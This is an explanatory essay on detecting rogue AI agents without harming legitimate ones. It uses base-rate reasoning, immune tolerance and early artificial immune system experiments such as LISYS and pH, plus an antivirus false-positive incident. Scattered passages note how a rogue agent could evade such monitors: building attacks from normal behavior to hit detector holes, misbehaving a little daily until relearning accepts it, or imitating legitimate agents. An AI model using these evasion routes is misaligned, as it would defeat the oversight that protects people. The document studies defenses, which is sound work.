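People who know a detector's accuracy but forget the base rate tend to expect most alarms to be right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that has the same numbers as the example above, then applies the formula to software that looks for break-ins. Its example is a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in and gave a false alarm on only one harmless event in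 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be wrong. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, about 98 percent would be wrong.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that looked for unusual behavior gave false alarms at least ten times too often. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but he suspected that one of the main tests had made them look better than they were, because the attacks changed between training and testing while the harmless traffic did not. These results are too old to tell us much about current detectors. Axelsson also acknowledged that the base rate was his own assumption, and he thought it equally unproven that detectors could never be good enough.

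Applying his analysis also requires deciding what to count. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, and most of them may be harmless even if the agent is rogue. If the defense judges each action separately, the base rate is likely to be much lower than one in 10,000, so the false positive rate per action has to be lower too.

Having a person check every alarm would be difficult, since 10,098 alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours. Axelsson cited research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

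### When to act on an alarm that is probably wrong

The right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_FP be the cost of removing a legitimate agent, C_FN the cost of leaving a rogue in place, and p the probability that a flagged agent is rogue. If the defense removes the agent, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, assuming that removing a real rogue does no harm. If it leaves the agent running, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Removal is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which simplifies to

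p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed rogue does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the threshold for removal is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. A flagged agent in the example has about a 1 percent chance of being rogue, so the defense should remove all 10,098 flagged agents, even though that means removing about 101 legitimate agents for every rogue. If each wrongful removal counts as one unit of harm, this policy causes 9,999 units through wrongful removals and 1,000 through the one rogue it misses, compared with 100,000 if the defense did nothing.

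Autoimmune harm can therefore result from a sensible policy as well as from a malfunction. An observer could not tell which from the 9,999 wrongful removals without knowing the relative costs of the two kinds of error. If a missed rogue cost only 50 times as much as a wrongful removal, the same policy would cost 10,049 units, compared with 5,000 for doing nothing. The two options cost the same when a missed rogue costs 101 times as much as a wrongful removal.

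Johnson (2013) explains that makers of smoke alarms similarly set them to go off too often on purpose, sometimes over burnt toast, because failing to go off in a real fire would be much worse. Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine, applied the same reasoning to bodily defenses such as panic, pain and vomiting, and called it the smoke detector principle.

*Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (Nesse, 2005) gives the example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, while being caught by a predator is equivalent to losing 300,000. The impala should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. This threshold is the energy used in running divided by the loss from being caught. It differs slightly from the formula above because the impala uses energy to run even when the predator is real, but the difference hardly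 matters when the two quantities are this unequal.

Nesse concluded that 999 of every 1,000 flights at this threshold would be false alarms. That is true of noises that only just justify running, but louder noises are more likely to come from predators, so the share across all flights is lower, as Nesse's own calculations show. When the costs are the same and one cue in ten comes from a dangerous source, 89 percent of responses are false alarms. A better detector, for which the cues from dangerous and harmless sources are twice as far apart, reduces the harm and lowers the share to 65 percent.

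The principle applies most directly to defenses that are either on or off. For defenses that vary in strength, Nesse recommends strengthening the response only until a further increase would do more harm than good. Coughing four times an hour takes twice as much energy as coughing twice, but probably doesn't clear an infection twice as well. A counter-rogue defense could similarly pause an agent before deleting it. If a pause did one-hundredth of the harm of a removal, pausing all 9,999 legitimate agents would do about as much harm as removing 100 of them. Pausing would reduce the total harm only if it also stopped the rogues and somebody released the legitimate agents promptly.

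Nesse's impala example considers one decision at a time, but some evolutionary models of immunity weigh deaths from infection against deaths from immune damage over a whole life. They predict more sensitive immune systems where infections are deadlier and less sensitive ones where immune damage is deadlier, much as the cost threshold would suggest. They also predict that, other things being equal, longer-lived animals have less sensitive immune systems, possibly because a longer life gives the immune system more occasions to attack the body.

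### How small daily risks add up

False positives also accumulate when a defense runs every day. Suppose engineers reduce the chance of removing a given legitimate agent to 0.01 percent a day. If each day's result is independent, the agent's chance of surviving a year is 0.9999^365, or about 96.4 percent. The defense would wrongly remove about 3.6 percent of legitimate agents in that year, or nearly 36,000 of the 999,900. At the original false positive rate of 1 percent, applied daily, it would remove about 97 percent of them.

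Errors on different days are unlikely to be fully independent, because an agent with unusual but legitimate work will look unusual every day. In the extreme case, the defense removes the same 100 agents each morning, and their owners restore them each afternoon. The number of wrongful removals over the year is about the same as if the defense had removed different agents each day, so a yearly average would not show that all the harm falls on the same 100 owners.

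Repeated checks also give the defense more chances to catch a rogue it missed the first time, so checking less often isn't always better. But small daily losses can add up to more than the danger justifies. Nesse suggests that rules against parking beside fire hydrants may be an example. The chance that a fire truck needs a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000, and decades of lost parking may outweigh the benefit of easier access.

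### What a second detector adds

The defense can reduce wrongful removals by requiring a second detector to agree before it acts, much as a T cell needs co-stimulation. If the second detector has the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the first, and their errors are independent, it flags only 1 percent of the first one's 9,999 false alarms. That leaves about 100 false alarms, but the defense also misses roughly one more rogue.

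But the two detectors may make some of the same errors. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms and flags 1 percent of the other half, about 5,050 wrongful removals remain. The table compares several arrangements, again with a wrongful removal counted as one unit of harm and a missed rogue as 1,000.

| Arrangement | Rogues removed | Legitimate agents removed | Share of removals that are correct | Total cost |
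|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 11,000 |
| Two independent detectors, either can remove | almost 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% | 19,900 |
| Two independent detectors, both must agree | 98 | 100 | 50% | 2,100 |
| Two detectors that share half their false alarms, both must agree | 98 | 5,050 | 2% | 7,000 |
| Three independent detectors, two must agree | almost 100 | 300 | 25% | 330 |

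Adding a detector can nearly double the wrongful removals if either can act alone. The majority vote does best because it reduces both wrongful removals and missed rogues. It misses about three rogues in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a single detector. This supports Schrom and colleagues' suggestion that voting may ease the sensitivity tradeoff, but only if the detectors' errors are independent.

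Shared errors are easy to overlook because testing each detector alone would give a false positive rate of 1 percent whether the two shared half of their errors or almost none. To measure the overlap, engineers would have to run both detectors on the same harmless agents and count how often both flag the same agent.

### How T cells act by quorum

The immune system appears to get reliable decisions from many much weaker detectors. Many T cells can respond to the body's own tissue even after testing in the thymus. According to Levine (2014), a physicist, autoimmune disease would be almost universal if any one of these cells could start an attack. With about a million different receptors and a great many protein fragments, the chance that no T cell would respond to any part of the body is about 1 in 10,000.

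*Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* (Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty, 2013) proposes that T cells avoid attacking the body's own tissue by deciding collectively. A few activated T cells cannot produce enough growth signal to outcompete the regulatory T cells around them, but a larger group, or quorum, can. The thymus removes some of the T cells that respond to the body's own proteins, so a fragment of one of these proteins should usually activate too few cells to reach a quorum.

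Yin, Melton and colleagues (2023), in *How persistent infection overcomes peripheral tolerance mechanisms*, use made-up probabilities to illustrate how requiring several T cells to respond together helps distinguish foreign fragments from the body's own. If each T cell has a 50 percent chance of responding to a foreign fragment and a 40 percent chance of responding to one from the body, the chances for a single cell differ by a factor of only 1.25. If ten cells must all respond, an attack on the foreign fragment is about nine times as likely as an attack on the body's own.

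Requiring all ten cells to respond would also make the immune system miss almost every infection, because they would all respond to a foreign fragment only about once in 1,000 times. A quorum works better with a large pool of cells. With 1,000 independent T cells and a quorum of 450, a foreign fragment would trigger an attack about 99.9 percent of the time, and one of the body's own fragments would do so less than 0.1 percent of the time. By the law of large numbers, the share of cells that respond stays close to its average in a large pool. *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019) also uses this law to explain the model.

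Estimates for real immune systems involve smaller groups. According to *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (2023), a fragment from the body would activate 10 to 30 T cells in the model of Butler and colleagues, and a foreign one 50 to 100, so the best quorum is about 40. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* cites experiments that put the minimum quorum at about 30. It also found that statistical methods could tell T cell populations apart using a few dozen receptors, but could not reliably classify a single receptor. This evidence makes collective decisions plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the body's tolerance depends on them.

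A quorum cannot replace the earlier test in the thymus. If 200 T cells could respond to one of the body's own fragments and the thymus removed half, the remaining 100 would look just like a normal response to a germ. *An integrated view of immunological tolerance* (Bretscher, 2022) likewise argues that if the thymus released too many self-reactive cells, they would activate one another instead of being shut down one at a time.

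A long infection may also cause autoimmunity despite the quorum. In computer simulations, Yin and colleagues found that the risk of autoimmunity rose with the number of viral fragments that T cells were targeting. Some of the T cells activated by the virus could also bind weakly to the body's own proteins. Once activated, they needed less stimulation to respond again, so they could join the cells already reacting to the body and bring the total above the quorum. This might explain why Epstein-Barr virus leads to multiple sclerosis only occasionally and after a delay. The mechanism was still untested, and Yin and colleagues proposed experiments in mice to test it.

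Engineers would have a similar problem if one real attack made every detector more sensitive at the same time. A thousand copies of the same detector reading the same logs would also be useless as a quorum. If the detectors used different evidence, an attacker would have to forge many signals instead of one to provoke a false alarm.

### Unknown costs, changing base rates and shared errors

The cost threshold depends on estimates, and Schrom and colleagues warn that the severity and probability of the worst attacks are notoriously hard to estimate in cybersecurity. If a missed rogue were estimated to cost more than about a million times as much as a wrongful removal, then under the formula the defense should remove all 1,000,000 agents, including those it had not flagged. Anyone who assumes that a single missed rogue could cause a catastrophe on the scale Joy feared will reach the same result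 unless they also estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

Wrongful removal does more harm for some agents than for others, so a single threshold for every agent will be wrong for many of them. If deleting the hospital's scheduling agent by mistake did 100 times the usual harm, a missed rogue would do only ten times as much harm as that mistake, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. An alarm that is right 1 percent of the time might justify deleting an agent that sorts old newsletters, but it would not justify deleting the scheduling agent.

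The base rate can change quickly when rogue agents copy themselves. If the number of rogues in the example rose from 100 to 10,000, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct instead of 1 percent. But a defense that counts its false alarms as confirmed rogues may misjudge the base rate. If it counted all 10,098 alarms from the original case of 100 rogues this way, it would estimate the base rate at about 1 percent, a hundred times too high, and conclude that half of its alarms were correct. It might then lower its threshold and produce still more false alarms. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may involve a similar loop, in which people react to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger and become more prone to further attacks.

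Even a correct estimate of rising danger doesn't always justify a more sensitive defense. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modeled an animal that must eat to survive but may meet a predator while eating. Under the standard formula, the animal should flee more readily when predators are common. They found that if predators are likely to remain common, it should often flee less readily, because hiding uses up its energy and it will face the same danger later with less in reserve. If hiding didn't reduce its reserves, the standard result would hold.

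A hospital under constant attack could be in the animal's position. It can pause its scheduling agent for an hour during a brief alarm, but not for a month, because patients still need operations. But if removing a rogue agent ends the threat, the animal model fits poorly, and a higher base rate is still a good reason to act on weaker evidence.

The formula also adds up harms as if the harm from each removal were independent of the others. A hospital with ten interchangeable scheduling agents may run almost normally after losing one, but losing all ten could stop its operating rooms. Ten thousand wrongful removals spread across as many organizations would therefore probably do less damage than the same number concentrated in one region's hospitals.

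Whether wrongful removals are scattered or concentrated depends partly on how similar the agents are. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent and its errors on the 999,900 legitimate agents are independent, the number of false alarms in one round of checks will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If the legitimate agents are instead identical copies doing the same work, and the detector either clears them all or flags them all, the same rate means a 99 percent chance of no false alarms and a 1 percent chance of 999,900. The average is 9,999 in both cases, so the cost formula gives the same result for both. People can plan for the steady stream of mistakes that independent errors produce. With identical copies, the detector could remove every legitimate agent at once, after a long series of tests that had probably found nothing wrong.

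## Experiments with artificial immune systems in computer security

The error rates in the examples so far were made up. Computer scientists have measured real ones in artificial immune systems, which copy particular mechanisms of the body's defenses, including several that prevent autoimmunity. Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico did much of the early work. Its experiments show roughly how much each mechanism reduces false alarms and how many attacks it causes the defense to miss.

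### Negative selection in a computer

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues adapted negative selection, the test that T cells undergo in the thymus, to detect changes in computer files. Their method splits a file's bits into strings of equal length, which represent the self. It then generates random strings as candidate detectors, deletes any that match a self string, and compares the remaining detectors with the file at regular intervals. Because none of these detectors matched the original file, a match means that the file has changed.

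Two strings match if they have the same symbols in at least r neighboring positions. For example, 10110 and 00111 agree in the second, third and fourth positions, so they match if r is 3 but not if r is 4. A small r lets each detector match many possible intruders. It also makes a random candidate more likely to match the self, so the computer has to discard more candidates.

Forrest and colleagues worked out how many candidates the computer must generate. For strings of l bits, the chance q that two random strings match is approximately

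q ≈ ((l − r) ÷ 2 + 1) ÷ 2^r

With 32-bit strings and r = 8, this is 13 ÷ 256, or about 5 percent. If one string in the file changes at random, k detectors all miss the change with a probability of (1 − q)^k. To keep the chance of a miss down to m, the defense needs about −ln(m) ÷ q detectors, where ln is the natural logarithm. A candidate becomes a detector only if it matches none of the n self strings, which has a probability of (1 − q)^n. Dividing the number of detectors by this probability gives

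candidates needed = −ln(m) ÷ (q × (1 − q)^n)

A defense that is allowed to miss 10 percent of changes to a file needs 46 detectors. Finding them requires testing roughly 8,300 candidate detectors if the file has 100 self strings, and 1.5 million if it has 200. The number of candidates doubles with about every 13 strings added. A file of 200 strings, at 32 bits each, is only 800 bytes, about a paragraph of text.

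A stricter matching rule greatly reduces the number of candidates needed. With r = 11, the same 200 strings require only about 1,300 candidates, although the defense must keep about 410 detectors instead of 46. Forrest and colleagues recommended choosing a rule for which q is close to 1 ÷ n.

Real programs were also easier to protect than the formula implies. In one test, the researchers infected a small program of 655 strings with a simple virus called Timid. With r = 9, ten detectors found the infection in all 100 trials. Generating those ten detectors took about 7,300 candidates, whereas the formula, which assumes that the self strings are random, predicts roughly 100 million. The strings in real programs are not random.

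As long as the file stays the same, there are no false alarms, because the computer has already deleted every detector that could raise one. But a routine software update triggers the same alarm as a virus. Forrest and colleagues thought the method best suited to data that rarely change, so it is poorly suited to most of what an AI agent does.

### A self made of behavior

A program's behavior may stay the same even when its data change, so Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. They mainly studied sendmail, which delivers email and has full control of the computer it runs on. For each call, they listed which calls normally followed within the next few, and counted any pair missing from the list as a mismatch.

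To find out what was normal, the researchers sent 112 artificial messages that differed in length, content, forwarding and other features. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but added only about 1,500 entries to the list of normal behavior, and new entries almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. Even a complicated program had a small and stable self, at least under these conditions.

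They then compared other activity with the list. The figures below are for a window of six calls.

| Activity | Share of pairs that were mismatches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary programs other than sendmail | 5–32% |
| An attack that makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| An attack that overloads sendmail's error log (four runs) | 1.5–4.2% |
| Two users' accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | 1.8% |
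| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| An attack through an old mail address called "decode" | 0.3% |

The forwarding loop is a user mistake, not an attack, yet its share of mismatches was six times that of the decode attack. Any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the loop. A defense that killed every program above such a threshold could therefore shut down an organization's email because two people had set up their forwarding carelessly.

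The experiment did not measure a false positive rate. Whenever a normal message caused a mismatch, the researchers added it to the list, so by the end normal messages caused none. They wanted to repeat the work on a mail server in everyday use. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, did collect normal behavior from live users and artificial tests, and again found that short sequences distinguish normal from abnormal operation well.

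Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who had taken over another user's account. This limitation is serious for a defense against rogue AI, because a rogue agent may be using access it legitimately holds.

### LISYS and its human second signal

Hofmeyr and Forrest extended the approach to a whole network in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*. Their system, LISYS, encodes each new connection as a 49-bit string that identifies the two computers and the type of service. Each computer on the network holds 100 random 49-bit detectors.

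A new detector goes through a four-day trial period, which Hofmeyr and Forrest call the tolerization period. If it matches any connection in that time, the system deletes it and generates another. A detector that survives can raise an alarm only after ten matches, and its match count falls by about one a day. The alarm goes to a human operator, whose confirmation serves as co-stimulation. If the operator confirms an attack within a day, the detector can become a long-lived memory detector that needs only one match to raise an alarm. If the operator does not respond, the system treats the alarm as false and deletes the detector.

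The hospital defense described earlier deleted an agent when the technician was asleep. If LISYS's operator is asleep and doesn't answer an alarm, LISYS instead deletes the detector that raised it. This default protects the self, but if the attack was real, LISYS loses a detector that could have recognized it the next time.

Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS on traffic from 50 computers in a university department. Over 50 days they logged 2.3 million connections and filtered them down to 1.5 million, which contained 3,900 distinct strings. They also recorded seven real incidents, mostly probes for weaknesses but including at least one break-in. In simulations based on these data, LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. At about 25,000 connections a day, that is roughly 7 false alarms per 100,000 connections.

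They also varied the safeguards to see what each contributed. When they shortened the trial period from four days to half a day, false alarms rose from 1.7 to 15 a day. Co-stimulation cut false alarms to about a third, and requiring ten matches instead of one cut them to about a tenth. However, attackers can evade the ten-match rule by making few connections or spreading them over a long time.

Even at this low rate, most alarms would be false. The seven incidents occurred during 50 days of recording, in which LISYS would have raised 88 false alarms at 1.76 a day. If each incident counts as one alarm, only about 7 percent would be correct. An operator can easily check two alarms a day, but a defense that disconnected the computer behind every alarm would have disconnected a legitimate one about 88 times to stop seven attacks. Hofmeyr and Forrest did not let LISYS act on its alarms, and they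 compared incorrect automated responses to autoimmune responses.

The test was also easier than a real network would have been. The researchers removed the traffic to web and file servers, because these servers constantly communicate with new computers and have no stable pattern of connections. They then simulated normal traffic by drawing at random from the recorded connections, so the self never changed during a simulation.

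### A harder test of LISYS

In *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System* (2003), Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest removed some of these advantages. They recorded 62 days of traffic on a network of 17 machines, filtered less of it, and replayed it in its original order. They also carried out five attacks with a security scanner and inserted them into the recording.

The researchers compared LISYS with a program that memorized every distinct packet (a small unit of network traffic) from the first 30 days and flagged anything new. That program caught 97.7 percent of the attack packets but raised 101.7 false alarms a day, while LISYS caught 61.4 percent and raised 4.1 a day. In 120 runs with different random detectors, LISYS detected four of the attacks in most runs, but it detected the shortest attack, which had only 12 packets, just once.

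The network was much quieter than the one in the first test, so 4.1 false alarms a day amount to about 60 per 100,000 packets, nearly nine times the earlier rate. Glickman and colleagues got this result after lengthening the trial period to 20 days and raising the alarm threshold from 10 matches to 100. They tuned both settings on part of the same recording they used to measure performance, attacks included, so the rate on a new network could well be higher.

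They also observed that false alarms can come in clusters, as attacks do, because legitimate users who start doing something new often do it many times in a row. This weakens the protection a match threshold gives against false alarms, which relies on the assumption that only attacks cause many matches in a short time. The hospital's scheduling agent would have the same problem on the night it rebooked a whole day of operations.

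Much of LISYS's advantage came from fairly ordinary ideas. When the researchers gave the memorizing program looser matching and feedback from an operator, its false alarms fell to about 20 a day while it still caught at least 80 percent of attack packets. Giving each computer its own way of encoding connections, which imitates differences between people's immune systems, did not significantly change the average result. Neither did memory detectors, although the attacks came only a day apart, so a long memory had little chance to help. The experiment supports particular safeguards, such as a long trial period and a second signal, more than imitating the immune system as a whole.

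### Slowing suspicious programs

By 2000, commercial security products could kill programs and block entire networks, but according to *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (2000), these features were not widely used because the risk of acting against a legitimate user was too high. Somayaji and Forrest tried to make each false positive less harmful, since they thought eliminating false positives was infeasible when legitimate users keep doing new things, systems keep changing, and the same action can be legitimate for an administrator and an attack for anyone else.

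Their system, pH, is an addition to the Linux operating system that watches every program's system calls. It is short for process homeostasis, after the small adjustments by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. When a program makes unusual calls, pH slows it down. The delay before each call doubles with every unusual call among the program's last 128:

delay = 2^(number of recent unusual calls) × a constant

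With the constant that Somayaji and Forrest used, one unusual call among a program's last 128 delays each new call by 0.08 seconds, which a user might not notice. Four unusual calls delay each new call by 0.64 seconds, and ten delay it by 41 seconds. If the program goes back to normal, the unusual calls drop out of the last 128 and the delay shrinks.

They tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a computer. Delays alone stopped one, which exploited sendmail, by stalling it for at least two hours. In the other two, which used a remote login program, the intruder still got in but had a very slow connection. pH stopped both with a second measure, which prevented a program with too many unusual calls from starting another program. This measure is a hard block, so delays alone were not enough to stop all three attacks.

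Somayaji and Forrest also ran pH on their own computers and described several autoimmune failures. Small programs that displayed a clock or the battery level behaved so repetitively that pH soon treated their normal behavior as fully learned, and then slowed them when the user moved a window. The same happened with the program that controls the screen, where the delays could freeze the user's entire session. Somayaji and Forrest could prevent most of these problems by starting and stopping the screen program a few times so that pH could learn the pattern.

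These misidentifications happened because pH measured how well it had learned a program's behavior by counting the program's calls. A clock program makes thousands of calls an hour without doing anything new, so the large sample contained little information. The hospital's three months of training data were similarly limited because no surgeon fell ill during that time.

The delays could also outlast their cause. In one of the login attacks, the intruder's command program inherited a delay of 0.64 seconds and kept it permanently, because pH updated delays only for programs whose normal behavior it had learned, and this program was not one of them. The delay hampered an attacker in this case, but a legitimate program that inherited one in the same way would also keep it. A user with full control of the computer could cancel a delay by hand, but someone would have to notice it first.

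Somayaji and Forrest recognized that an attacker could provoke a false alarm by triggering harmless but unusual behavior so that pH would slow a program down. Slowing a program does less damage than killing it, but a scheduling agent that waits 41 seconds before each step is of little use to a hospital. They also suggested killing any program after a delay of about 30 minutes. That would stop patient attackers, but it would turn a reversible mistake into a more serious one unless someone intervened within the half hour.

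### Scaling and blind spots

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley tested negative selection on real network traffic and reported a "severe scaling problem". Such a problem can arise because, under the 1994 formula, the number of candidate detectors grows exponentially with the size of the self.

However, the formula can be far too pessimistic. It implies that only about one random detector in 120 million would match none of the 3,900 strings that Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded, which would have left LISYS with practically no working detectors. But 77 percent of its detectors were past their trial period at any given time. Real traffic is far from random, and a detector on trial for four days is not exposed to every rare connection. How badly negative selection scales therefore depends on the data and on how thoroughly the defense tests its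 detectors.

Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection is still useful, but works best as a filter for removing bad detectors while another method generates the good ones. The filtering matters most for autoimmune failure. A modern defense could create its detectors by training a neural network and still discard any that respond to anything in a large sample of legitimate behavior.

*On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* argues on theoretical and experimental grounds that engineers copied negative selection too naively and that it is unsuitable for detecting network intrusions.

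Negative selection has a known weakness: no permitted detector can match certain intruders. Suppose the self consists of the strings 0001 and 1000, and r is 3. A detector can match the intruder 0000 only if it begins or ends with 000. If it begins with 000, it also matches 0001, and if it ends with 000, it also matches 1000. Negative selection deletes it in either case, so no detector for 0000 can exist. Hofmeyr and Forrest call such strings holes. An attacker can look for holes by building an attack from pieces of normal behavior.

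Tolerance creates holes, because the more kinds of legitimate behavior a defense learns to ignore, the more material an attacker has for building an intrusion it can't detect. A larger r produces narrower detectors and fewer holes, but the defense needs many more detectors to cover the same range of intruders. To address the holes, Hofmeyr and Forrest encoded connections differently on each computer, so that a hole on one might not be a hole on another. In their tests, this improved detection of intruders similar to the self by up to a factor of three.

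Garrett (2005) surveyed the main kinds of artificial immune system and asked whether each was effective and different from existing methods. He found that all of them largely met these criteria, but only two certainly met both.

### When legitimate behavior changes

LISYS adapts to change by replacing its detectors. Each one lasts 14 days on average unless it becomes a memory detector, and its replacement goes through a new trial on current traffic. If a department installs a new service, detectors that match it are gradually replaced by ones that tolerate it. About half of the old detectors would remain after ten days if nothing else removed them. Co-stimulation removes those that cause false alarms sooner, because a detector is deleted if nobody confirms its alarm within a day.

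To test the value of continually replacing detectors, Glickman and colleagues froze them after a 30-day trial period. The frozen version raised more false alarms than the full system with the same trial period. This is direct evidence that a defense should keep relearning what is normal, although it comes from one network over about a month.

Replacing detectors regularly helps less if the self changes very quickly. The system then keeps deleting detectors that match new legitimate behavior, and most of the remaining ones are still being tested. Such a defense would attack the self less often than one with fixed detectors, but it would also detect very few threats.

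Relearning also gives an intruder a chance to have its attacks accepted as normal. During its four-day trial, a detector cannot tell a legitimate connection from an attack, so it learns to tolerate anything that happens regularly. Hofmeyr and Forrest accepted this risk because they assumed that attacks are rare. A rogue agent that misbehaved a little every day would violate that assumption, and after a few weeks almost every detector would have learned to ignore the misbehavior. pH involved a similar tradeoff. Allowing it to accept new behavior quickly reduced false alarms but made it more likely to learn an attack as normal.

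*Self Tolerance by Tuning T-Cell Activation* proposes adjusting each detector's threshold instead of replacing the detector. The idea comes from a hypothesis that a T cell becomes harder to activate if it constantly receives weak signals. A detector that matches the scheduling agent a few times every day would become less sensitive to it and react only to a sudden increase in matches. This might prevent many false alarms about routine work, but it would do little to prevent them on the unusual night when the surgeon fell ill. An attacker could also increase its activity slowly enough for the detectors to adjust.

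### Danger signals and artificial dendritic cells

Some researchers, following Matzinger's danger theory, concluded that a defense should look for damage as well as unfamiliar activity. Hofmeyr and Forrest had already hoped to replace LISYS's human operator with automatic evidence of harm, such as a network slowdown or an alarm from a separate detector on the affected computer. Kim, Bentley and colleagues, several of whom worked on danger theory, still considered immune-inspired intrusion detection appealing in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008), years after Kim and Bentley had criticized negative selection.

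The best-known design of this kind is the dendritic cell algorithm, developed by Julie Greensmith, Uwe Aickelin and others. It simulates dendritic cells, the immune cells that give T cells their second signal. Each artificial cell records which programs are active over a short period and collects signals about the state of the computer. Some signals, such as a burst of network errors, suggest danger, and others suggest normal operation. Once a cell has collected enough signals, it labels its period dangerous or safe. A program's score is the share of its appearances that fell in dangerous periods.

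This approach could help prevent autoimmune failures. An unusual program scores low if nothing bad happens while it runs, so the scheduling agent could rebook a hundred operations without raising an alarm as long as the network and databases stayed healthy. But the algorithm links programs to damage by timing, so it can still attribute an attacker's damage to the agent if both are active in the same hour. Using many cells that sample different periods helps only if the agent is also active at other times.

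Critics have questioned whether such algorithms add anything to older methods. Each artificial cell in effect adds up weighted signals and compares the total with a limit, which is one of the simplest ways to classify data. The result depends largely on how the designers choose and weight the signals. If heavy database traffic counts as a sign of danger, the algorithm will report danger whenever the hospital is busy.

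### From 50 computers to open populations of agents

In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Forrest and colleagues describe system-call monitoring, LISYS and pH as successes, but decades old. They call for a fresh look, partly because much software now runs in self-contained units that start, copy themselves and disappear somewhat like cells. *The evolution of system-call monitoring* reviews the commercial products that grew out of the early research, along with the attacks people devised against it.

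The early experiments are still useful for comparing safeguards. A longer trial period, a second signal and a higher threshold each reduced false alarms by a factor of three or more on the same traffic, and each should plausibly work for AI agents too. The size of the reduction could be quite different for agents, because it depends on how varied their legitimate behavior is.

The false alarm rates transfer much less well. LISYS produced about 0.035 false alarms per computer per day in the first test and 0.24 in the second, even though both networks belonged to the same university department. If alarms grew in proportion to the number of computers, a network of 10,000 would have about 350 a day at the first rate and 2,400 at the second. Because the rates differed about sevenfold between two such similar networks, we can have little confidence in any prediction for a hospital full of AI agents.

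Experience with pH suggests that AI agents with many uses would be the hardest to protect from mistakes. Programs with narrow jobs, such as the one that handles logins, settled into a stable pattern within a day or two. Large programs with many uses, such as the web browser and the text editor, tended never to settle, so pH neither slowed them down nor protected anyone from them. An AI agent that can browse, write code and send messages is more like the browser than the login program, so a defense like pH would have to either leave it alone or risk many false alarms. An agent that only sorts newsletters should be much easier to monitor, which is a reason to give agents narrow jobs where possible.

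Open populations also change in ways that the recordings did not capture. New agents arrive from outside, and a company may update the model behind thousands of agents overnight, changing how they all behave. LISYS would need days to learn to tolerate the change, and until then its detectors could raise alarms about every updated agent at once, too many for an operator to check. The networks in the experiments had at most 50 computers, and their users changed habits one at a time.

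The attacks in these experiments were also fixed in advance. None of the attackers knew how the detectors worked or adapted to them, whereas a capable rogue agent might study a defense and imitate the legitimate agents around it. Engineers could test a defense against such behavior by letting an AI agent attack it repeatedly while other agents do ordinary work under changing conditions.

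## Case reports of defensive software that damaged the systems it protected

LISYS never acted on its alarms, and pH ran on its inventors' own computers. Commercial security products, however, have acted without human approval on millions of machines for decades, and a few have done serious damage. After the worst failures, the company responsible often publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and how its staff fixed it.

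Post-mortems are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen and of how it unfolds, but not of how often it happens, because companies write them about disasters and not about updates that worked. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and filters traffic for many websites, described replacing one of its detection files every five minutes, or about 100,000 times a year at that pace. One of those files caused a worldwide outage. The defense could fail more often than once in 100,000 updates, because other files may have blocked a few legitimate visitors without anyone writing a report.

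### Mistaking a trusted file for a virus

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update, numbered 5958, to its virus descriptions. The description of one virus, W32/Wecorl.a, also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many of its basic services. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice from the same day, reports the problem on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, McAfee's program blocked and quarantined the file, which made the computer shut down. The security news site Krebs on Security (2010) reported that some machines restarted repeatedly and others lost their network connection.

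The lost connections made the repair much harder. Many organizations used a central McAfee tool to send updates to all their computers. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that this tool appears to have spread the faulty update faster and could not undo the damage because the affected computers were offline. McAfee soon released a corrected update and a repair tool. In instructions reprinted in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, the company warned customers not to restart an affected computer until they had finished the repair.

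According to McAfee's chief executive and one of its engineers, as relayed by 404 Tech Support, an employee had altered the company's test environment to match a defense customer's, and nobody had changed it back. The altered environment hid the fault on Windows XP Service Pack 3, so the update passed testing. APS-1 has a similar cause. Without AIRE, the thymus doesn't display some proteins, so it can't test T cells against them.

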